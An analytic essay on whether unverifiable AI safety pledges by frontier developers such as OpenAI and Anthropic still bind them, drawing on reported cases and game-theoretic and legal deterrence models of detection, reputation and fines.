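# Whether AI safety commitments that nobody can verify still bind the companies that make them

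## What an unverifiable safety commitment is and what it would mean for it to bind

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, often called frontier developers, have made many public promises about safety. A commitment, or pledge, here means a developer's public statement that it will or will not do something. Governments asked for some of these pledges, and companies volunteered others. Rivals and the public often cannot see whether a company is keeping its pledges.

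On 5 July 2023 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, set up a team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), it promised this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", where "compute" means computing power. The managers who divided up the chips could check whether OpenAI kept this promise, and the researchers waiting for chips could check roughly, but a rival could not. Even the researchers had trouble, because nobody had told them what the 20% meant. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites a source who said it might have meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year, or a percent or two for three years and the bulk in the fourth. OpenAI had also written that it expected many teams to contribute, so it could have argued that chips used elsewhere in the company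 counted.

A developer may also promise not to train a model past some dangerous level of ability until it has matching safeguards. Anthropic (2023) made this kind of promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first issued in September 2023. Once a model reaches a set threshold, for instance in helping with chemical or biological weapons, the company has to upgrade its security or its controls on use. The staff who run the tests know the results, but a rival sees a model only when it is released, perhaps long after training ended, and never sees one that the company keeps to itself. The tests can also understate a model's ability if the staff don't try hard enough to draw it out. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques for doing this, though it thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low.

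Another such commitment concerns a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because anyone who copies them has the model. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 pledge to protect unreleased weights with cybersecurity, a programme against insider threats and limits on who can access them. Publishing the details of these protections would help a thief, so in 2024 Anthropic gave only a high-level account of its plans, which included requiring several people to approve access to the weights and using fake weights as bait. Even the company may be unsure whether its protection works, since a skilled thief may leave no trace.

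### Who can check, and when

All three pledges are unverifiable in the sense that rivals and outsiders cannot observe at the time whether the company is keeping them. Insiders may still know, and a court may find out later.

| Pledge | Rivals, now | Insiders, now | Courts, after an accident or lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A share of computing power for safety research | Cannot see how the company divides its chips | Managers and the team know, if someone has defined the share | Can order allocation records and question managers |
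| No training past a danger threshold without safeguards | See only the models that come out | Testers and training staff know | Can compare test logs with the dates of training runs |
| Secure storage of weights | See almost nothing | Security staff know the controls, perhaps not whether they held | Can reconstruct the controls after a theft |

Courts can compel documents and testimony under oath, including evidence that has little to do with the case itself. Elon Musk sued OpenAI over its nonprofit mission, and a jury heard the case in 2026. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI until the end of 2024, testified that the company had launched test versions of ChatGPT in India through Microsoft without initial safety or board approval, according to Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud*. The jury sided with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as KTVU's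 *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reported, so no finding of breach supports her account. But the public still heard it, more than a year after she had left. Managers who expect a court to examine their records within a few years have some reason to keep the company's safety commitments in the meantime.

An unverifiable pledge need not be cheap talk, the game theory term for a message that requires no sacrifice to send, cannot be checked and carries no penalty in itself if false. A pledge that rivals cannot check this year may still carry a penalty if the facts emerge later. How strongly that penalty deters a breach depends on the detection probability, the chance that someone able to punish the breach learns of it. An insider who knows of a breach but is afraid to speak does not raise that chance. Kahn's sources talked anonymously because they feared for their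 jobs or their shares. Under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing employees could lose vested equity if they criticised the company. Altman said that he had not known of the clause, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was changing the paperwork.

Vague commitments, though, do not become verifiable with time. In 2023, companies promised the White House that they would run "bug bounty" schemes, which reward outsiders who report flaws in their systems. Anyone can read the rules of these schemes, but nobody can call a weak one a breach. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, told Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* that even a bounty that excludes many problems with the models arguably complies. OpenAI's 20% was both hidden and vague, since outsiders could not see the chips and insiders had no agreed way to count them.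 A court can order a company to produce its records, but it will have a harder time applying a standard that the company never set. It may treat the whole statement as puffery, the legal word for talk too vague or promotional for anyone to have relied on.

### Binding force is a difference in conduct

Whether a pledge binds depends on its binding force, which is the difference between what the company does and what it would have done without the pledge. This comparison is counterfactual because nobody can observe the same company in the same year without its pledge.

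Whether a promise changed a company's conduct is a separate question from whether the company kept it, as two hypothetical cases show. Suppose a developer would have given 12% of its compute to safety research without any promise, but it promises 20% and delivers 15%. It has broken its promise, yet the promise still raised the share by three percentage points. Another developer would have given 25% anyway, promises 20%, and delivers 25%. It has kept its promise, but the promise had no effect. Companies have good reason to make promises of the second kind, which earn goodwill for what they already planned to do, so a list of kept pledges is weak evidence that pledges bind. At the end of their audit, Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did for each commitment, for instance within six months of signing, partly so that readers can tell whether the commitment changed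 anything.

About half a dozen people told Kahn that OpenAI's Superalignment team never got anything close to the promised 20% of compute, and that managers routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. OpenAI did not respond to his questions. If the sources are right, the company broke its pledge, at least on the natural reading that the compute was for that team. But nobody outside the company can tell whether the team would have received even less without the pledge.

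A record without known breaches does not prove that companies kept their pledges. Suppose companies make 40 unverifiable pledges and break ten, and each breach has a 10% chance of being detected. On average one breach comes to light, and the chance that none does is about 35% (0.9^10). If companies had broken only two pledges and each breach had a 50% chance of being detected, one breach would again come to light on average. We cannot distinguish the two cases by counting known breaches unless we also know the detection probability, which is unclear when pledges are unverifiable.

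The breaches that become public are also not a random sample. The shortfall in compute hurt an identifiable team of about 25 people, whose co-leader, Jan Leike, resigned and wrote publicly that they had been "struggling for compute". No employee has a similar grievance when a server is badly guarded. Companies also report on themselves, and they probably report small failures more readily than large ones. So the known cases probably lean towards breaches that hurt someone inside the company and trivial ones that the company was happy to admit.

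A lack of public evidence does not by itself show that a company broke a commitment. Wang and colleagues gave a company a zero when they found no adequate public documentation, but apart from one pledge on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish any. The companies' average score of 17% for weight security therefore measures disclosure and is weak evidence of how well they guard the weights.

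### Breach and revision

A breach is conduct that departs from a commitment while the commitment still stands. A revision is an open change to the commitment, or its withdrawal. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished its latest round of evaluations three days after the three-month interval set by its policy had ended, which was a minor breach. In the same update, it revised the policy by extending the interval to six months, explaining that it wanted to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. After that revision, an evaluation in the fifth month would not be a breach.

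Even a small revision to a safety policy can change what a company has committed to. In May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote in its policy to exclude sophisticated insiders from its higher security standard. The standard had previously explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic published eight versions of the policy between September 2023 and May 2026, including a complete rewrite in February 2026. Semafor reported that the rewrite dropped an earlier pledge to pause development when safeguards were inadequate.

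A company that can easily revise its safety commitment seldom needs to breach it, so it can have a perfect record of compliance even if the commitment barely binds it. Revision still has an advantage over a hidden breach, because critics, employees and rivals learn of it at once and can object. If a breach is unlikely enough to be detected, a company that cares only about its own interests would rather keep the text and quietly ignore it. A company that rewrites its commitment in public presumably thinks that ignoring it would do the company some harm.

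### What could make a pledge bind

If pledges do bind without inspection, something else must press companies to keep them. The obvious candidate is reputation, because customers, recruits and officials may stop trusting a company once a breach comes out. That pressure depends heavily on outsiders detecting the breach. Internal governance can work without them. A board or a safety officer can hold up a launch that would break the company's promise, if they have the power and are willing to use it. Ordinary staff can also invoke the promise by refusing work, complaining, resigning or talking to reporters.

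Legal liability takes effect later, through the courts. A company that misstates its safety practices may be liable under consumer protection law, securities law or a disclosure statute such as California's SB 53, which requires developers to publish safety information and penalises false statements about it. A heavy enough penalty might deter a calculating company even when it is unlikely to be caught, because such a company weighs roughly the penalty multiplied by the odds of being caught. Each of these channels has its own evidence, and one can fail while another works. For example, an engineer might still be able to use a pledge to make her case in a meeting, even if the pledge has no effect on the company's reputation.

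### The main pledges, 2023 to 2026

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September and Apple in July 2024. According to Wang and colleagues, the signatories promised to attack their own models to find dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect model weights, and reward outsiders who find flaws. They also promised to develop ways to mark AI-generated content, report publicly on what their models can and cannot do, research risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change and cancer. The July text covered only models more powerful overall than any then on the market. Nobody created a mechanism to monitor whether the companies kept their commitments.

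Anthropic's September 2023 policy was an early safety framework, a developer's published policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised governments that they would write such policies, with thresholds at which they would act to reduce risk. Transformer noted that summer that the United States still had no binding rules to ensure that they did. Each company writes its own framework and mostly judges its own compliance. Anthropic has added some checks. Staff can report suspected violations, and since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, can request an outside review of its risk reports. The company selects the reviewer, but the Trust must approve the choice.

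The newest pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary and fits on one page (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and put an independent board committee in charge of the whole process. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), notes that the text suggests only that legislation may make sense "over time".

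The accord's external auditor is the only feature in this chronology that might contradict the claim that none of these pledges came with inspection. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company works with an "independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses whether its controls are "operating as intended", meaning as the company intended. The auditor reports to the board committee, and the clauses on the four layers contain no duty to publish anything. Business Standard points out that there is no government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. Rivals and the public will therefore know only what a company chooses to tell them. The audit is useful to the board, but it is not inspection, in which someone the company did not choose examines its controls and tells others what they found.

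An audit still matters inside the company, and may matter later in court, because the auditor is one more person who knows what the company did and a judge may one day order the company to produce the audit report. Outsiders can also check whether the companies meet a few of the accord's dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, after a meeting on 3 December 2026, the White House said the companies had agreed to hire their auditors by the end of that month and to aim for a first committee meeting on compliance by 31 January 2027. A company can prove that it has hired an auditor by naming one, but outsiders still can't see whether the auditor found anything or whether the company then fixed it.

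The signatories also said they would meet regularly to establish standards, and those meetings are where rivals are most likely to learn how seriously the others take the accord. But Crowell & Moring warn that the meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued AI developers for allegedly coordinating to "pace" development.

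## Game theory of promises that rivals cannot check

A developer that promises to hold back a training run wants its rivals to believe it whether or not it plans to keep the promise, and its rivals know this. Game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what other people choose, have worked out when rivals should still take such a promise seriously, and how much that depends on the odds of catching a breach.

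### How much cheap talk can convey

The basic model of cheap talk is about facts, not plans. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, imagined a sender who knows something and a receiver who acts on the sender's report without being able to check it. They looked for equilibria, meaning combinations of behaviour in which neither side would gain by changing its own part. In every equilibrium the sender in effect reports only a range in which the truth lies, and the receiver can learn more when the two sides' interests are closer. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in their *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found mistakes in one of the proofs and repaired it. The theorem stands.)

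Suppose a developer's precautions deserve a score between 0 and 100, every score is equally likely, and the developer would like officials to believe a score 10 points above the true one. Officials couldn't rely on an exact claim, because they would subtract 10, the developer would add another 10, and so on. But they could still learn something if the developer said only "weak" or "strong". If developers below 30 say "weak" and the rest say "strong", officials will infer average scores of 15 and 65. A developer at exactly 30 would like officials to believe 40, which is equally far from both averages, so it gains nothing by switching words. Officials could tell five ranges apart if developers wanted to exaggerate by only 2 points, but they would learn nothing if developers wanted to exaggerate by 25, because no dividing line would work.

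So a rough safety claim may be rough because nobody would believe a finer one.

In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue that talk can matter even when it doesn't directly change anyone's payoff, because people respond to it and their responses do change payoffs. They attribute some economists' view that such talk must be worthless to a verbal confusion. They concede that there is always a "babbling" equilibrium, in which listeners ignore everything and speakers may as well talk nonsense. But they find this an absurd prediction when the speaker has no reason to lie, since real listeners start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

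Farrell and Rabin apply two tests to statements about the speaker's own plans. A promise is self-committing if the speaker would want to keep it once the listener believed it. It is self-signaling if only a speaker who plans to keep it would want the listener to believe it.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Two imaginary developers, Alder and Birch, have each promised to restrain themselves. Each can keep that promise or race. Each cell gives Alder's payoff and then Birch's.

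| Prisoner's dilemma | Birch restrains | Birch races |
|---|---|---|
| Alder restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Alder races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Birch holds back, Alder gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If Birch races, Alder gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better either way, and the same goes for Birch, so both race and get 1 each, when both could have held back and got 3 each. A promise by Alder to hold back doesn't change this, because even if Birch believes it, Birch still does better by racing, and Alder still does better by breaking its word.

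Now lower the payoff from racing alone from 5 to 2, and leave everything else as it was.

| Stag hunt | Birch restrains | Birch races |
|---|---|---|
| Alder restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Alder races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The stag hunt is named after a story about hunters who need each other to bring down a stag but can catch rabbits alone. In this game, each of two developers, Alder and Birch, prefers restraint if the other restrains itself and racing if the other races. Alder should hold back if it thinks Birch is more than 50% likely to do so, and a promise from Birch might raise its confidence past that point. The promise is self-committing, because Birch would want to keep it if Alder believed it. But it isn't self-signaling, because even if Birch planned to race, it would want Alder to hold back, since its payoff would then be 2 instead of 1. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued that the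 promise therefore gives Alder no information. Farrell and Rabin saw the force of this argument but suspected that talk would still do a good deal to help the hunters cooperate.

Their own payoffs require more trust. Each hunter gets 9 if both hunt the stag and 7 if both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts the stag, that hunter gets 0 and the other gets 8. Hunting the stag is therefore worthwhile only if a hunter is at least seven-eighths sure that the other will do the same. Real people may keep their word more often than this kind of calculation implies. In the laboratory experiment *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, both cheap talk and seeing the opponent's last move improved cooperation.

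### Which game developers are playing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, analyse the competition between states to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches the best humans at every mental task). They start with the prisoner's dilemma that supporters of racing assume. They then argue that racing is more dangerous than its supporters admit and that winning may be worth less, because a rival can steal the leader's model weights or sabotage its data centres. They also place a higher value on mutual restraint, arguing that cooperation reduces the danger of catastrophe and perhaps of war. With these changes, the game becomes a stag hunt.

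Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that their numbers only express a ranking, so their conclusion is as strong as the arguments for each change. The last change looks the weakest for company pledges, because they treat verification and enforcement as ways to make cooperation more likely in practice, and these pledges cannot be verified.

A company's temptation to cut safety depends heavily on how it feels about losing to a rival. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes a 2016 model of a race in which each firm chooses how much safety to give up for speed, given a level of "enmity" between firms. At zero enmity, a company values a rival's safe victory as much as its own, so it has no reason to cut safety. At full enmity, it values a rival's victory no more than a disaster, and cutting safety becomes tempting. A founder who believes that a particular competitor must not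 win is at the high end of this scale, even if that founder sincerely worries about accidents.

Both sides may also prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint, which game theorists call deadlock. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paid pairs of people to choose between safe and unsafe development over several rounds. In each round, each player earned 2 if both were unsafe and 1 if both were safe. Only the risk of a setback, which grew with each player's share of unsafe choices, could turn this into a dilemma. If executives think the risk is small and speed is good for everyone, they have no shared interest in restraint that a promise could protect.

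The participants were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, or when they were falling behind. Their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices, and raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no detectable difference. The findings about opponents and race position come from exploratory analysis after the planned hypotheses had failed, so they need repeating. Still, people who copy their opponent's last move look more like stag hunters than like players who race whatever happens. Unlike these participants, though, a developer cannot see a rival's move if the rival trains its model in secret.

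Nobody has shown that all frontier developers face the same payoffs. A company that expects winning to bring lasting dominance may face a prisoner's dilemma while its rival faces a stag hunt. In that case, the rival's willingness to restrain itself won't be enough to sustain the agreement.

### When repeated play makes restraint worthwhile

Developers decide repeatedly whether to keep a promise, because they start new training runs every year. A company that breaks its promise this year can lose its rivals' cooperation later.

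Suppose each developer holds back until it detects a breach, after which both race for good. A developer's payoff in a given year is T if it breaches while its rival holds back, R if both hold back, and P if both race. Its patience, δ (delta), is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value today of one unit of payoff next year. The probability that the rival detects a breach in the year it happens is q.

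By breaching once, a developer gains T − R this year. With probability q the rival finds out, and the breacher then gets P where it would have got R, every year from next year on. A loss of one unit a year, starting next year, is worth δ + δ² + δ³ and so on, which adds up to δ/(1 − δ). The expected loss is q(R − P) times that sum, so restraint holds if

δq(R − P)/(1 − δ) ≥ T − R.

In the prisoner's dilemma table, T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1. The differences T − R and R − P both equal 2, so they cancel, leaving q ≥ (1 − δ)/δ.

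| Patience δ | Lowest q at which restraint holds |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 1 |

At δ = 0.9, a one-in-nine chance of detection each year is enough. Gossip, departing staff or an occasional leak might supply that much, so a pledge may hold without any formal inspection. At δ = 0.5 detection has to be certain, and at lower values of δ even certain detection isn't enough. A larger temptation also raises the required q. If T were 11, it would rise from 0.11 to 0.44 at δ = 0.9.

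These numbers rest on generous assumptions. The two developers are equal, and their payoffs never change. A breach is all or nothing, and the rival either detects it at once or never does. The rival never raises a false alarm, and a developer that holds back can't infer from its own poor results that the other is racing. A developer that detects a breach always punishes it by racing forever, even though this gives it 1 a year when it could have 3, and both developers would be better off if they forgave the breach and started again.

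Late discovery weakens the threat of punishment. If the facts come out in a lawsuit and the punishment starts five years later than in the basic model, q must be at least 0.19 at δ = 0.9.

### What a promise adds to a repeated game

Even when the condition is met, the two developers may not cooperate. If each expects the other to race, racing is the best reply. At δ = 0.9 and with certain detection, each developer earns a total value of 30 if both hold back and 10 if both always race. If one always races against a rival that holds back until it detects a breach, the racer gets 14 and its rival 9. Payoffs in this order make the game a stag hunt. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) makes the general point that the threat of retaliation and the promise of reciprocity can make a repeated prisoner's dilemma resemble a stag hunt.

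A promise can therefore influence behavior here, though it can't in a single prisoner's dilemma. Farrell and Rabin give the example of two dominant firms, one of which tells the other, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." If the firms are patient enough, the proposal is self-committing. It usually isn't self-signaling, because a firm would want its rival to cut output even if it didn't plan to do the same. Still, antitrust law discourages such conversations between competitors, which suggests that lawmakers think cheap talk sometimes works.

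When breaches are hard to detect, restraint requires more trust, even if it is still possible. Suppose Alder must choose between always racing and holding back until it detects a breach, and expects Birch to do one or the other. With certain detection and δ = 0.9, Alder should hold back if it thinks there is at least a 6% chance that Birch will too. At q = 0.12, barely above the minimum for sustaining restraint, Alder needs to be at least 86% confident, because a racing Birch could exploit it for years before it noticed. The payoff from holding back alone doesn't appear in the repeated-game condition, but it affects how much trust a developer needs before it will show restraint. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* calls the potential loss from holding back alone "exposure" and lists low exposure among the factors that favour cooperation.

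### Short races and decisive leads

A developer's patience, δ, also depends on the chance that there will be a next round. A developer might value next year's payoff at 95% of this year's but think the race has a one-in-five chance of ending first. Its effective δ is then 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76, and the required q rises to 0.32. If everyone knows which round is the last, cooperation fails from the start. Nobody has anything to lose by breaching in the last round, so there is no cooperation left to protect in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Fernández Domingos and Han kept their players from knowing which round would be the last by giving the game a 20% chance of ending after each round once the minimum of five was over.

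*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* notes that very fast progress may also make the race more like a one-shot game, even if no company pulls far ahead, because regulation and liability would be too slow to catch up.

A company with a decisive lead, one so large that rivals can neither catch up nor retaliate, has little reason to value their future cooperation, so its effective δ drops. If a breach has a 50% chance of producing such a lead, the rival's punishment works only half the time, and the required q at δ = 0.9 doubles to 0.22. If the chance is 90%, no detection probability is high enough, even before counting the extra prize for winning. Repeated play therefore gives the least support to promises about the final stretch of a race, when breaking them may do the most damage.

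### False alarms

Developers see clues about each other's conduct, but these can be misleading. A rival that releases a strong model early may have broken a pledge to pause training, or it may have found a better algorithm.

Edward Green and Robert Porter studied this problem in 1984 for firms that secretly agree to limit output. Each firm in their model sees only the market price, and a low price may mean that a member has cheated or that customers bought less that month. The firms respond to a sufficiently low price with a period of full competition before returning to the agreement. These price wars break out even though every firm has kept the agreement. The firms know this, but they still compete because a firm that expected low prices to go unpunished would cheat.

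Suppose that in the developers' example, any year when both hold back carries a 5% chance of a false alarm that ends cooperation for good. At δ = 0.9, the value of cooperating falls from 30 to about 24. Each developer then has less to lose by breaching, and may be punished even if it keeps its promise. To deter a breach, the probability that it raises an alarm must now be at least 0.21, almost twice the 0.11 that was enough without false alarms.

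Shorter punishments do less harm to innocent developers but also deter less. If the developers race for only five years after an alarm and then make peace, q has to reach 0.27 even when there are no false alarms. Vague pledges make these problems worse, because companies that disagree about what counts as a breach will see breaches where the other side sees none. Clearer wording would reduce these mistakes without giving rivals more access to secrets.

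### Reputation as a belief about type

In the calculations so far, each developer knows what the other wants. Two papers from 1982, one by David Kreps and Robert Wilson and the other by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, dropped that assumption. They treated reputation as what others believe about a player's hidden preferences, or "type". In their standard example, a chain store faces one possible competitor after another. Fighting a newcomer is less profitable than sharing the market, so competitors would ignore threats from a store whose preferences they knew. But if they think there is even a small chance that the store likes fighting, an ordinary store may fight the early newcomers to deter later ones.

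A safety pledge could work in the same way. Some companies may be committed and keep their word even when it harms their business, while others are calculating and keep it only when it benefits them. A calculating company might honour expensive pledges for years so that customers, recruits and rivals believe it is committed. The pledge would then bind even a company that doesn't care about safety.

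A company can build a reputation for keeping its promises only if others can see its good conduct. Suppose rivals think there is a 20% chance that a company is committed to its promise, and that a calculating company would breach it in half of all years. If they could observe its conduct, one clean year would raise their estimate to 33%, and ten clean years would raise it above 99%. If only one breach in ten comes to light, one year without scandal raises the estimate to just 21%, and ten such years raise it to 29%. A company therefore gets little credit for keeping a promise that nobody can check, so it has less reason to keep it.

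Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson proved in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (2004) that when monitoring is imperfect, a player can't permanently keep a reputation for conduct that would not be an equilibrium if everyone knew its type. *Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships* (2004) describes their setting, in which a long-lived player faces a succession of short-lived opponents who don't know its type.

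A good reputation can itself weaken a company's incentive to keep its promise. Suppose the public is 99% sure a company is committed, and that damaging rumours arise in 5% of years for honest companies and 20% of years for companies in breach. After one rumour the public is still 96% sure, because it attributes the rumour to bad luck. A calculating company can therefore breach now and then with little damage to its reputation. If it keeps doing so, the rumours accumulate and the public eventually learns that it isn't committed.

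The theorem is about the very long run, so a reputation that is bound to fade may still last for years, possibly longer than the race. The theorem also doesn't cover a company that meets the repeated-game condition, because keeping the pledge is an equilibrium for that company anyway.

Other economists have questioned the assumption that a player's type is fixed. *Reputation and impermanent types* (Wiseman, 2008) and *Impermanent Types and Permanent Reputations* both allow it to change. If a company might get a new chief executive, board or owner at any time, the public can never be completely sure what type of company it is dealing with. An old scandal counts for less because the people responsible may have left, and past good conduct needs confirming, so the company always has some reputation left to earn.

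A model in which a company's type can change seems to fit AI companies better than one with a fixed type. But a promise made by current leaders is weaker evidence of what the company will do under their successors. A company can keep renewing its reputation only if its type lasts long enough for people to learn something about its future conduct from its present conduct.

### Costly signals

A company can try to prove its sincerity by giving something up, but this is informative only if a company that plans to breach would not find the sacrifice worth copying. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines four kinds of these costly signals that the United States could use to try to convince its adversaries that it would never use powerful AI to threaten their survival. The paper is about states, but the four signals have rough equivalents for companies.

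Tying hands means making a later breach more damaging to the company, for instance by promising in public so that breaking the promise hurts its reputation. This changes what the company wants to do later, but only if somebody notices the breach, so q matters just as much as before.

A developer can also spend money up front on a safety laboratory, which is a sunk cost, or agree to keep paying for it, which Patell and Guest call an installment cost. Rivals may be able to see the building and the staff. But the money is gone whether or not the company keeps its pledge, so the payment doesn't make a later breach less attractive. At best it reveals whether the company is careful or plans to exploit its rivals' trust, and it may not do even that. If that trust is worth 3 to a careful company and 5 to an exploitative one, the exploitative company will copy any payment the careful one is willing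 to make. Patell and Guest find the same problem with states, since an aggressive state gains more than a restrained one from being left alone until it is strong enough to attack.

Reducible costs are costs that the payer can recover by behaving well. For example, a company could place money in escrow with a third party that returns it if the company keeps its pledge. This gives the company a direct financial reason to keep the pledge, even if people would soon forget a breach. But the third party has to find out whether the company kept it, and the less likely it is to detect a breach, the larger the deposit has to be.

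Costly signals don't remove the need for checking. A company can spend heavily at the start, where rivals can see it, and still break its promise later. A signal that changes the company's later incentives works only if someone can discover the breach. The most drastic alternative is to make the forbidden act impossible, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. They point out that adversaries would then have to be confident that no secret AI system existed elsewhere, and confirming that might require intrusive tracking of computing power.

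Two further difficulties in their paper apply to companies almost unchanged. A penalty that looks large today may look trivial to whoever controls powerful AI, and leaders who are sincere now may change their minds or lose their jobs before the promise matters. The law can also give talk consequences by penalizing false statements. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* studies such cases, which lie between the usual assumptions that people can lie freely and that they can't lie at all.

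### The numbers that theory cannot supply

The equations take q and δ as given. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), for example, assumes a chance that an unsafe developer is found out and loses its whole market. The effect of that risk also depends on what rivals do. If two equally fast developers are both unsafe and each has a 10% chance of exposure, each expects to lose only 1% of the market benefit it would get with no risk of exposure, because it takes over the other's customers when the other is caught.

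Nobody can estimate the actual value of q from the known breaches alone, and q would differ between a pledge of chips and a pledge to guard model weights.

Patience is just as hard to observe. Executives don't publish the rate at which they discount the future, and they may not know it. That rate also depends on their private guesses about how long the race will last. An executive who expects ten more rounds, and doesn't otherwise discount the future, has a δ of 0.9 and will keep the promise in the example above only if the chance of detection is at least one in nine. One who expects two more rounds has a δ of 0.5 and will breach unless detection is certain. Even if both sign the same pledge with equal sincerity, it might bind only the one who expects a longer race.

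## Severe penalties with low odds of detection

A rival that discovers a breach can only respond by racing too, so the developer that broke its commitment loses at most the benefits of cooperation. A court can impose a larger loss, because legislators can in principle set the fine for breaking a safety commitment so high that even a small chance of paying it outweighs the gain from a breach.

### Becker's trade-off

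Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, assumed that people break a law when they expect to do better that way than by spending their time and money on something else. For a company that cares only about the average result, the threat of a fine works if

p × F > g,

where p is the chance of having to pay, F is the fine and g is the gain from the breach. Suppose a developer could gain $1 billion by secretly training a model it had promised not to train, with a 5% chance of being caught and fined. The fine has to exceed $20 billion. If the company would have to pay only five years later, and values next year's money at 90% of this year's, the fine has to be about $34 billion.

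The 5% must cover every step between the breach and the payment. If there is a 20% chance that an outsider learns of the breach, a 50% chance that a regulator then takes up the case and a 50% chance that the regulator wins it, p is 5%.

Actual fines are much smaller. California's SB 53 caps them at $1 million per violation. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue for makers of general-purpose models, or $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in revenue. The table shows the largest gain that each fine can outweigh.

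| Fine | p = 5% | p = 20% | p = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $50,000 | $200,000 | $500,000 |
| $1.5 billion | $75 million | $300 million | $750 million |
| $20 billion | $1 billion | $4 billion | $10 billion |

If the penalty were $1 million per violation, a court would have to find 20,000 separate violations for the total to reach $20 billion. The 3% fine would deter the $1 billion breach only if the company had more than a 67% chance of paying it.

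Becker took large fines seriously because catching offenders is expensive, whereas a fine only moves money from one party to another. If offenders care only about the average penalty, a government can save money by cutting enforcement almost to nothing and raising the fine to match. But Becker showed that attitudes to risk also matter. A 5% chance of a $20 billion fine and a 50% chance of a $2 billion fine both cost $1 billion on average, yet people who dislike risk fear the first more and people who enjoy it fear the second more. Shareholders with money in many companies may not care which they face. A founder whose whole fortune is in one company probably should, though people who found AI companies may not be especially risk-averse.

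In his model, the expected penalty should equal the harm done plus the cost of catching the offender, so that only offences worth more than that to the offender go ahead. If the breach does $10 billion of expected harm to other people, the fine at p = 5% would be at least $200 billion.

### Companies that cannot pay

A company cannot lose more than it has. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of a person with $30,000 who treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. An electric utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because it would never have to pay for most of it.

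If p = 5% and a company can pay at most $100 billion, no fine can deter it from a breach worth more than $5 billion. A breach that might win the AI race could be worth more than that. A start-up that will run out of money next year unless its new model succeeds has almost nothing to lose. A high market valuation doesn't help much, because it depends on investors' hopes and the company's staff, which a court can't seize.

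In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish offenders who cannot pay the full penalty from offenders who escape detection, two problems that earlier writers had often treated as one. A larger fine can make up for poor detection, but only until it reaches the value of the company's assets.

Clear pledges can make the problem less severe. Suppose an accident would do $100 billion of harm, the developer has $50 billion, and a $3 billion precaution would cut the chance of an accident from 10% to 5%. If the developer must pay for any accident, the precaution saves it 5% of $50 billion, or $2.5 billion, which is less than the precaution costs, so it has no financial reason to take it. If the developer must pay only for accidents that happen after it skipped the precaution, taking the precaution saves it 10% of $50 billion, or $5 billion, which is more than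 the cost. Shavell proved more generally that a negligence rule, under which careful parties owe nothing, can induce proper care from parties too poor to pay for all the harm they might do. A law that penalised only accidents following a broken pledge would work the same way, provided a court could establish afterwards whether the company had kept its pledge.

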